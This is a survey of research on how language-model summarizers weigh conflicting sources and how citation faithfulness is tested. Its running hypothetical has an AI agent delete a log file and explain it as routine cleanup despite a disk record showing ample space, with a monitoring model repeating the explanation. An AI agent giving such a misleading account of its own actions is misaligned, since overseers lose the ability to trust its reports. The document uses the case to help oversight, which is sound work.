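Repeated paraphrasing and translation have had mixed effects. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while most changes to scientific sentences happened in the first round. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes built up as models repeatedly translated a text, although stricter prompts and a suitable temperature reduced the distortion.

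### How a summary can score well and still lose its sources

Some earlier studies concluded that language models summarize as well as people or better, partly because the models' summaries contained fewer unsupported claims. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested this conclusion with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five collections of documents. Software split each summary into single claims and checked them against evidence. The factuality score is roughly the share of claims that the evidence supports.

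When the software checked summaries against only the source document, the models outscored the human writers on one of the five collections, which pairs research papers with popular-science articles. The models scored between 0.72 and 0.75, and the human articles scored 0.69. On the other four collections, which ranged from Chinese fiction to European law, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models. Liu and colleagues explain that science writers often add true background that isn't in the paper, and a source-only check counts it as unsupported. The human score recovered once the software could also search the web.

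So the models' advantage was limited to one kind of writing and one kind of check. Human raters also found the human summaries more faithful and more informative overall, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent.

But even a perfect factuality score would reveal little about source cues. Suppose a summary of the log-file case says "The deletion was routine cleanup." Software that searches the case file will find this claim in the monitoring note and may mark it as supported, but that establishes only that somebody made the claim, not who made it. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* likewise argues that metrics based on agreement with the source miss some distortions.

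Factuality scores also don't measure omissions, such as leaving out a disk record. A summary that read only "The agent deleted a log file" would get full marks.

Adding source cues can lower the score, since every attribution is one more claim that might be wrong. Some of the most valuable cues are hard to find in any single document. If the engineer didn't mention the monitoring note, a reader would have to compare the two messages to see that one repeats the other. Software looking for a passage that supports "the engineer was repeating the note" might not find one, in which case the summary would score higher without that sentence.

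## How language models choose between conflicting sources

When sources disagree and a summary gives only one answer, the summarizer has in effect graded the sources. For example, a summarizer that writes only "The deletion was routine cleanup" has ranked the agent's statement above the disk record that contradicts it. An intelligence officer making the same choice would have to record a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. A language model doesn't record its grades, so researchers infer them by changing the sources and checking whether the answer changes.

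### Measuring a hidden grade

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) took descriptions of 373 invented people, buildings, products and other things, and made copies with one detail changed, such as a date of birth. This gave them 7,440 pairs of plausible but contradictory records. Because everything was fictional, a model couldn't answer from what it had learned in training.

They invented the sources too: newspapers, government agencies, named people and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. A real newspaper's reputation and politics could have influenced the models' choices.

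Each model received two conflicting records and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigned to each letter, first without sources and then with them:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.62 when A comes from an agency and B from a social media user. The difference, 12 percentage points, is its preference for the agency. "Preference" here means only this shift in probability. The subtraction removes any leaning toward A that is unrelated to the sources. Models often favor an option because of its position, so the researchers also ran every pair in both orders.

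### Institutions over individuals

The 13 models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All 13 preferred a record with a source to one labeled "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 of them ranked both agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

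Nothing in the records showed which source was right. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. Across 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significantly stronger than the actual one in 139 cases and the opposite of it in 38. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that 12 models' stated rankings of news outlets, journals and shops often differed from the choices they made. Asking a summarizer which sources it trusts is therefore a poor way to predict how it will weigh them.

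### When a weak source repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and varied how often the users' claim appeared:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the record | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the record shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single copy | 6.2 points |

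Attributing a claim to a second social media user made little difference unless the text of the claim also appeared twice. When it did, all 13 models favored the social media claim over the government's, even if both copies came from the same account. Repetition also makes claims more believable to people.

In the log-file case, the routine-cleanup explanation appears three times and the disk record once. A model that weighed text by how often it appears would become more confident in the cleanup explanation with each copy.

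Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. So the researchers retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. They kept an unchanged copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to match its answers, using this measure of error:

loss = 0.2 × D(student sees each record once) + 0.8 × D(student sees one record twice)

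D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher always saw each record once, so the student learned to answer as if the repetition weren't there. With an added instruction to consider credibility, the results were:

| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
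|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 78% to 79%. The training examples contained only newspapers and named people, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. But this was one small model working with tidy tables, and it learned to disregard repetition, not to tell a copy from a second observation. If two engineers had each checked the disk and written similar messages, the second message should count. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) instead supplies the model, before it writes anything, with keys that mark which records depend on the same source.

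### Newer models

The models in *Whose Facts Win?* date from 2024 and 2025. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested several much more recent ones on invented disputes, such as which cabinet holds a binder. In one test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the track records and measured how often the model's choice changed with them. Other tests repeated a report, added a second speaker who relayed the same observation, or gave the second speaker a separate observation. The last four columns show the change in the model's choices, in percentage points:

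| Model | Identified the better track record | Track records swapped | Report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

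All five models could nearly always identify the source with the better track record, but they differed widely in whether they used this information. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the better source, while Qwen3.8-27B never changed its choice when the track records were swapped. If the two reports differed only in their sources' track records, and those records were a fair guide, the odds would be 7 to 1 in favor of the better source, so GPT-6 Sol's behavior looks sensible. The scenarios also included an earlier trusted record, and the reports only partially identified the object, which may explain why some models made little use of the track records.

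Encouragingly, a separate observation affected every model in the table more than a second speaker reporting the same observation. Repetition moved only Claude Opus 4.7 substantially toward the repeated claim, and it moved GPT-6 Sol 23 points away from it. These effects also depend on the setup. When the evidence was arranged differently, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

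Instructions can change how much weight models give each source. Zhang and colleagues gave three older Qwen models a list of the relevant facts about each source, followed by an instruction to consider reliability, independence and timing. In the two larger models, the effect of swapping the sources' track records rose to about 65 points, from 1.0 in one and 4.6 in the other. The smallest model still did not use track records.

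Models seem to weigh sources less well when the sources are real websites than when the prompt spells out their track records. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models up to GPT-5 for a number, told them that a news site gave a different one, and asked again. The size of the revision correlated only weakly with the site's reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07). Newer and larger models were no better at using reliability. The models did have some information about the sites, since their own ratings correlated with expert ratings at 0.41. When they had to rate a site before revising their answer, the revisions followed those ratings fairly well.

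Less evidence exists on whether models consider how a source came to know something. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a new sentence that made a hypothesis more or less likely, introduced either as something "you learned" or as something "someone said". The average change in probability ranged from 16 to 29 points across 15 model setups, some using recent frontier models. The "someone said" wording reduced the change by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. Nobody knows how large the reduction should have been, but it is small for an anonymous source with no stated access to the information.

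Models can also give a source more weight because it sounds methodical. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, produce an estimate from a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed. One source described a plausible method and then gave impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for its sample. These statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the claim alone, although some flaws were hard for all of them to find. Telling the models to check the numbers also reduced their trust in valid statistics.

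### Reports that hide the disagreement

When sources conflict, a model can report the disagreement instead of choosing between them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to do this. Like other factuality checks, its software splits a report into single claims, but it compares each claim with every source document separately and flags the claim if one document supports it and another contradicts it. It would flag "Everyone should get vaccinated" if some documents listed medical exceptions, but it could pass a version that mentioned the exceptions.

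The researchers gave three models 100 sets of contradictory web passages and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. These are the shares of claims that the software flagged:

| Model | Plain request | Request to hedge and consider all views | Detailed rules on attribution and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

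About half the claims took one side of a dispute, and instructions hardly helped. But the detailed rules may have worked better than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues point out that "A reports X; B reports Y" can become two separate claims, each of which some document contradicts. A report that correctly attributed both positions would then score lower.

They also acknowledge that the score treats all documents as equal. A second measure, the conflict ratio, shows why this matters. For each claim it is

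contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

In the log-file case, suppose the software counts items 2, 3 and 4 as supporting "The deletion was routine cleanup" and the disk record as contradicting it, which gives a ratio of 1/4. If the software counted the three copies as one source, the ratio would be 1/2, so copying makes the disagreement look milder. The software might also label the disk record irrelevant because a row of figures doesn't mention cleanup, and then it would find no conflict.

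Telling four models about conflicts between sources improved their scores on a test of common misconceptions by 1 to 4 percentage points. But in one case, a model abandoned the correct answer about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore because several authoritative-looking pages agreed on the wrong one.

### Outlet names and missing background

Real outlets have reputations that models pick up in training. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed screenshots of news articles to seven small models that can process images, changing only the newspaper's name. They asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared each model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Their main model gave *The New York Times* odds of about 550 to 1 for "Yes" and the *National Enquirer* odds of about 100 to 1 for "No". Its ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with that of Media Bias/Fact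 Check, a website that rates news sources, though it made errors such as placing the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*.

The researchers also wrote a well-sourced and a poorly sourced version of each article. The main model rated a poorly sourced article credible when it carried a trusted outlet's name, and a well-sourced one not credible when it carried a distrusted outlet's name. The name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the evidence in the article. It outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models, while the reporter's byline and authorities quoted in the text had little effect. But the question was about the news source, so giving the name some weight was appropriate. When asked, the main model could tell which articles cited named sources. A one-sentence instruction to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the name's advantage by 89%, though this may not work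 everywhere, since Khan and colleagues found similar instructions largely ineffective.

A written background check would at least let the reader see why a source deserves trust. In *MEDIAREF*, Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets and had eight models write checks covering ownership, funding, bias and past errors. Even with the documents, the models' checks captured only 25% to 30% of the facts in checks written by people at Media Bias/Fact Check. GPT-5-mini made the fewest errors, but newer models were not clearly better at finding the facts.

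The checks were weakest where little evidence existed. Two of the researchers rated a sample of the checks from 0 to 3 for how much they helped a reader judge the outlet. Among 34 local outlets, 71% scored 1 or less. One model wrote that the local paper *The Jackson Sun* had no public record of failing fact-checks. This is probably true, but it may only mean that nobody had checked. Under the Admiralty code, such a paper should get an F (cannot be judged), but a reader could easily read the model's sentence as a better grade.

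Updating a check could also delete source information. In seven checks, one model replaced the opening points with a note that they were the same as before. In one, the lost points covered the outlet's location, ownership and funding.

*Brand-as-Memory* and *MEDIAREF* both use Media Bias/Fact Check as their standard, so they would share any mistakes in its ratings.

### Rank, access and independence

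There is a good case for ranking institutions above individuals, because agencies and newspapers have reputations to lose and often employ fact-checkers. Models can also adapt their rankings to the subject. In tests by Khan and colleagues, models chose papers labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but only 19% when it was computer vision. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official view.

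However, an institution's rank doesn't show how it learned a particular fact. A government agency may have taken its figure from a newspaper that took it from a social media post. A model that favors the agency would then be favoring the post, much as the agent's explanation received a B under the Admiralty code once the monitoring model had repeated it.

In the log-file case, the disk record is the best evidence in the file on whether the agent needed space. It is the only measurement of the disk, it doesn't depend on the agent's statement, and it comes from a system unaffected by the outcome. But it is a row of figures with no author. Suppose the engineer's message is signed and the monitoring model's note comes from a respected outside firm. A model that treated the disk record as having no source would probably rank it last.

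None of these studies tested system logs, and a model may have learned that they are usually reliable. Relying on track records might not solve the problem either, because the monitoring model has a good track record.

An overseer can test for some of this by having the model summarize the file again without the engineer's message. Because that message is a copy, removing it shouldn't make routine cleanup look less likely. If it consistently does over several runs, the summarizer is probably counting copies as evidence.

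## How citations are tested, and what the tests miss

An overseer who has only the summary can follow its citations but can't rerun the summarizer to see how it weighs its sources. A citation links a sentence to a document or passage, and most tests check only whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

### When a source supports a statement

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed the definition of attribution that researchers generally use. A statement is attributable to a source if a reader would agree that the statement is true according to that source. They wrote guidelines to help people apply this definition and tried them on conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

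Whether a statement is attributable to a source depends only on what the source contains, so a false statement can be attributable and a true one may not be.

The definition doesn't require a summary to say whose claim it is reporting. In the log-file case, a reader who applies it to "The deletion was routine cleanup" mentally adds "according to the monitoring model's note", so the sentence passes even though it presents the monitoring model's opinion as fact.

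### Citation recall and precision

Paying people to check every citation is expensive. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that automates the checking. A model receives a question and several 100-word passages, and writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three passages. Software then computes two scores.

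Citation recall is the share of sentences that have full support from their citations. Let s be a sentence and C the passages it cites. Let φ(C, s) equal 1 if those passages, taken together, support the sentence, and 0 if they don't. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The summary's recall is the average over its sentences. A sentence without a citation scores 0, even if it is true.

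Citation precision is the share of citations that score 1. To score 1, a citation c must belong to a sentence with a recall of 1, and it must not be irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these are true:

φ(c, s) = 0

φ(C without c, s) = 1

In words, the passage doesn't support the sentence alone, and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage.

Here is an invented four-sentence summary of the log-file case, with the items that each sentence cites:

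| Sentence | Items cited | Do they support it? | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a log file. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It was freeing disk space. | 2 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The deletion was routine cleanup. | 1, 3, 4 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| An engineer checked the disk. | 4 | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four sentences have support, so recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Four of the six citations score 1, so precision is 4/6 = 0.67. In the third sentence, item 1 (the operating system's record) is irrelevant because it shows only that the deletion happened, and items 3 and 4 support the sentence without it. The last sentence fails because the engineer's message doesn't mention checking the disk.

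The precision rule can penalize citing good evidence that supports only part of a sentence. Suppose the agent's statement reads "I deleted the log to free disk space", and the summary reads "The agent deleted a log file to free disk space", citing both the statement and the operating system's record. The statement supports the whole sentence, but the record supports only the deletion, so it counts as irrelevant. Dropping the citation to the record, which is the most solid evidence available, would raise the sentence's precision from 1/2 to 1.

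Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support, which their human raters credited. The choice of scoring rule can change a score a great deal. When *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored GPT-3.5's answers, precision was 39.5% under ALCE's definition and 72.3% under the paper's own, while recall hardly differed.

Recall and precision can also move in opposite directions. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B's citations for its own answers had 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. When a much smaller model trained for the task added citations to the same answers, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%.

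Neither score measures the quality of an answer. A system that copied the top passage and cited it would get nearly perfect citation scores, so ALCE scores fluency and accuracy separately.

### How software judges support

The function φ is an entailment model, a program that takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first. It is trained on a large number of text pairs labeled with the right answers. Given "A disk record shows 400 GB free" as the first text, it should output 1 for "The disk had free space" and 0 for "The agent lied".

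ALCE scores citations with an entailment model called TRUE. Gao and colleagues found that its judgments matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Average scores agreed much more closely, because errors in one direction mostly canceled errors in the other. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's recall was 75.3% when scored by TRUE and 74.7% when scored by people. These scores are therefore better for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular sentence is supported.

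The mistakes stop canceling when somebody uses the score to choose answers. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose by 8.6 points, to 83.9%, but the human score rose by only 4.6, to 79.3%. About half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that TRUE wrongly scored as supported. On a harder set of questions, most of the improvement was real. A company that tunes its summarizer to raise an entailment model's citation score should still have people check a sample.

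### Correct citations that the model didn't use

A model can attach a correct citation to a sentence that it did not get from the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is correct, but the model learned the answer in training and might have given it without using the document, then cited the document because it matched. They call this post-rationalization.

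A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used the passage to produce the statement. Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Recall and precision measure support but not causal effect, and the finished text looks the same whether or not the model used the passage.

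Some systems are designed to add citations after writing the answer. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory, then used software to find the most similar passage for each sentence and cite it. The answers were almost as accurate as those ChatGPT wrote when given the passages, but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%, because the sentences often didn't resemble any of the passages. A correctness test catches most of these citations, but it can't detect that a model wrote from memory if the model then found a passage that fits.

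Wallat and colleagues looked for this behavior in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model drafts an answer without citations before it writes the version with them. The experiment had four steps:

1. Command R+ answered a question from five retrieved documents and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, with no context.
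3. The model answered the same question again, with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase.

A bare phrase at the end of a document gives no information about the question, so a model that cited it was probably matching words. The results depended on which document the researchers had altered:

| Altered document | How often the model cited it |
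|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document it had not cited before | 57% |
| A document it had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often the model cited a document after a phrase was planted in it, in one condition, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The planted words may also have had some real influence on the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes they had none, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states. They tested one model, now over two years old, and call for tests on others. The experiment does show that matching words in a plausible document were often enough to get it cited.

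They also suggest changing the relevant information to see whether the answer changes, a test that an overseer could adapt. In the log-file case, somebody could edit items 2, 3 and 4 to describe the deletion as part of a software test. If the summary still contained "routine cleanup", the phrase would have come from the model's training rather than the file.

If the overseer opens the monitoring note and finds "routine cleanup" there, the citation has served its purpose, whatever the model did internally. Faithfulness matters more when the overseer doesn't open the note and takes the citation as a sign that the conclusion came from the evidence. A model that starts with a conclusion and then looks for support is also likely to cite the items that agree with it and leave out those that don't, such as the disk record.

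### How well deployed systems cite

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original article in the first three results. Yet the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, according to Computing's *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy*. Government Technology reports error rates of 37% for Perplexity, 67% for ChatGPT Search and 94% for Grok 3. The researchers also found fabricated links.

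This was a test of whether a tool could identify a source, not of whether its sources supported its answers. A few months later, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested support along with other qualities. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, whose journalists rated 2,709 answers to questions about the news. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, more than for any other kind of problem. This category includes claims that the cited source didn't support, answers with no sources, and sourcing claims that nobody could verify. The rates differed greatly between assistants:

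| Assistant | Answers with significant sourcing problems |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |

The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations" that gave an impression of research but didn't support the claims. Belgium's VRT received an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that listed nine VRT articles, including ones on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

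The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, because their report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work, and the findings support that argument. The journalists also asked the assistants to use content from the journalists' own organizations where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. But the raters, who worked in 14 languages, used the same criteria for all four assistants, so a general bias against AI companies wouldn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than Perplexity.

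The largest recent test is Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which examined the summaries that Google places above its search results. In March and April 2026, the researchers sent Google 55,393 trending searches and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into single claims and compared each with the pages its overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support: 7.0% didn't appear on any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages conflicted.

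Some of the unsupported claims may have had support that the researchers couldn't see, because they did not collect pages from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. The rate is also too high for weather and school closings, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

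Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result for medical questions. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from a medical benchmark. One was from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Across all the questions, the cited pages supported only 47.1% of the statements that had citations and could be checked. The researchers tested for support using HallOumi, a model built to check AI-written text against sources. In a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi found support for 54, while people found support for 67. Correcting for this difference raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

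Another 20.8% of the content in the overviews consisted of factual statements with no citation. If these counted as failures, as they do in ALCE, the corrected share of supported statements would be about 40%.

The two studies looked at the same product five months apart:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches on all subjects | Benchmark questions on health |
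| What the study checked | Every claim | Statements with a citation |
| Pages that could provide support | Any page cited in the overview | Pages cited for that statement |
| Claims or statements with support | 89% | 47%, or 57% after correction |

A likely reason for the gap is the choice of which pages count as support. A claim with the wrong link beside it passes if any page cited elsewhere in the overview supports it, but fails if only its own link counts. The stricter rule is more useful to an overseer, because a reader who wants to check a sentence will open the link next to it. Agnoli and colleagues point to their harder questions and different checking model. But harder questions probably account for only a small part of the gap, because support was just 52% on their simplest questions. The strictness of HallOumi doesn't account for it either, since people found support for only two-thirds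 of the sample. Nor does the subject, since health was the best category in the study by Xu and colleagues, with support for 95% of claims.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against checklists written by physicians. They found no relationship between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible explanation is post-rationalization, where the model answers from memory and then looks for matching pages. Another is that the pages themselves were out of date or contradicted the physicians' checklists. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

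Support may even have fallen as accuracy rose. The Decoder reports on tests of Google's search summaries by Oumi, the company behind HallOumi. When the summaries ran on Gemini 2, the links failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers. With Gemini 3, the answers were more accurate, but this figure rose to 56%. TechSpot reports that Google called the tests flawed because they didn't reflect what people search for, and notes that Oumi relied on AI tools that can make mistakes.

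Made-up sources, at least, seem to have become less common. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports on a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews of heart research. The researchers checked all 8,050 references and found problems in 11.5% of those by GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those by Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of these errors, only 0.6% were pure fabrications, while 77% involved a real identifier that led to a different article.

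A working link to the wrong article is in some ways worse than a broken one, because a reader who clicks and sees a real medical journal may look no further. But software can catch many of these errors. In a sample of 270 references, an automatic check that used a language model found 60 of the 62 that had problems.

### What a perfect score leaves out

The invented four-sentence summary is easy to repair. Without the unsupported last sentence and the irrelevant citation, it reads:

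> The agent deleted a log file (item 1). It was freeing disk space (item 2). The deletion was routine cleanup (items 3 and 4).

Recall and precision are now both 1. But this summary is arguably worse than "Several sources indicate routine cleanup", because it states the agent's explanation as fact and adds citations that make it look verified. It also leaves out the disk record, and neither citation scores nor factuality scores detect the omission.

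The scores don't reflect whether a source's author has a stake in the claim. Item 2 supports the second sentence equally well whether its author is the agent under examination or a neutral technician. The EBU report has several real examples. Asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and the Russian embassy in Ireland. The reviewer objected that the pages didn't mention the constitutional changes that had let Putin stay in office, not that they failed to support the answer. Asked where the 2026 World Cup would take place, Copilot used only pages from FIFA, which organizes the tournament, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football."

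Some researchers rate the cited pages separately, which partly fills this gap. Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on whether they named their authors, listed their references, gave dates and disclosed funding and conflicts of interest. Pages cited in AI Overviews did slightly worse than the top five ordinary search results on most of their measures. Xu and colleagues instead used credibility ratings for whole websites, and found that the cited sites were more credible than the first page of search results as a whole but slightly less credible than the top result. These ratings help a reader choose between websites, but a site can be reliable in general and still have a stake in a particular claim, as FIFA does when it describes its own tournament.

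Citation tests also don't check what evidence a source had for its claim. The monitoring note supports "The deletion was routine cleanup" whether the monitoring model examined the disk or only read the agent's statement. In one answer from the EBU study, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to a Wikipedia page, which in turn attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Even a perfect citation to the Wikipedia page would not have shown the reader who first made the claim or what they based it on. In another answer, Perplexity drew on a satirical column about Tesla owners without mentioning that it was satire.

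The scoring rule may make the problem of source independence worse. The third sentence of the repaired summary cites the monitoring note and the engineer's message, and both citations score 1 because each source supports the sentence on its own. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalize redundant citations because people often cite several sources to make a claim more credible. That is reasonable when the sources made separate observations. Here the engineer was repeating the note, so the second citation adds unjustified credibility, and the summary still gets full marks.

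The Tow Center found that AI search tools sometimes cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles instead of the originals. Citation recall and precision don't detect this, because a word-for-word copy supports a sentence as well as the original does. The Tow Center's researchers could identify the copies because they had started from the original articles and knew who published them. Someone testing a summary of an ordinary case file would first have to work out which items derive from which.

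## How to build summaries that keep their sources

A citation can take the overseer to the engineer's message without showing that the engineer was repeating somebody else. Several recent systems produce much more exact citations. They differ mainly in whether they look for sources before, while, or after the model writes. None of them records whether one source copied another, but database researchers worked out a way to do that in 2007.

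### Finding the sources before writing

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes CAMS, a system that collects claims from the documents before it writes anything. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits each document into single claims and copies out the words that support each one. Ordinary software then finds those words in the document and stores their position, because language models often miscount positions. If the software can't find the words, it drops the claim.
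2. Software groups claims that mean the same thing. Two claims belong together only if each follows from the other, which keeps "30 killed" apart from "47 killed". It also flags claims that contradict one another.
3. A small model scores each group for importance and for how well the copied words support it. The system picks the best groups, with a penalty for repeating what it has already picked.
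4. A language model turns these groups into sentences. It must end every sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used, such as [g3, g7].
5. An entailment model checks whether the copied words support every part of the sentence. The system tries at most twice to repair a sentence that fails, then drops it.

Because the identifiers lead to stored positions, every sentence in the summary links to real words in a real document, even if the models made mistakes. Guan notes that this does not guarantee accuracy, since the words may not support the sentence. In a test of the first step, 10% of the claims went beyond the words copied out for them, and 12% had a wrong detail filled in, such as a name or a date.

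Guan compared CAMS with a language model that cites whole passages and with Attribute First, an earlier system that selects short excerpts before writing:

| | Model citing passages | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that raters judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Time to check one claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Length of the cited text per claim | 95 tokens | 34 tokens | 22 tokens |
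| Conflicts between sources that the summary reported | 18% | 22% | 61% |
| Relative cost | 1 | 2.5 | 8 |

Most of the time savings came from replacing passages with short excerpts, which Attribute First also does. The three raters saw only the cited text, so these times don't include looking for evidence that the summary left out.

CAMS has a clearer advantage over Attribute First when several documents support the same fact, finding 64% of the supporting sources compared with 38%. A crude rule that simply cited more, by always adding the second-best document, found 57%, but only 55% of its citations were right, compared with 75% for CAMS.

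One of Guan's examples is a lot like the log-file case. A drug company blamed an impurity on an outside supplier, but FDA investigators traced it to the company's own plant. The model that cited passages wrote that the impurity was "linked to a third-party solvent supplier". It repeated the company's explanation without attributing it to the company and left out the investigators' finding. CAMS flagged the two claims as contradictory.

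An entailment model might not do as well with the log file. It would probably find no contradiction between "The agent was freeing disk space" and "The disk had ample free space" because both can be true, even though the second makes the agent's stated reason implausible.

CAMS also doesn't check for copying. It would probably group the monitoring note with the engineer's message, and it scores a claim as more important when more documents contain it. The engineer's copy would make "routine cleanup" more likely to appear in the summary, with two citations instead of one.

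When CAMS rewrites a claim to make sense by itself, it fills in missing subjects, times and places. A version for case files could also fill in the speaker, which looks like an easy improvement. For example, "I was freeing disk space" would become "The agent says it was freeing disk space".

### Labeling the sources while writing

In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add one or more provenance labels after each sentence of its answer. Each label gives a document, a sentence in that document, and a relation. The relation is "quotation" if the model copied or closely paraphrased the source, "compression" if it condensed the source, and "inference" if it drew a conclusion from it. In the log-file case, the sentence "The agent's explanation is doubtful" might have the labels (item 2, sentence 1, inference) and (item 5, sentence 1, inference).

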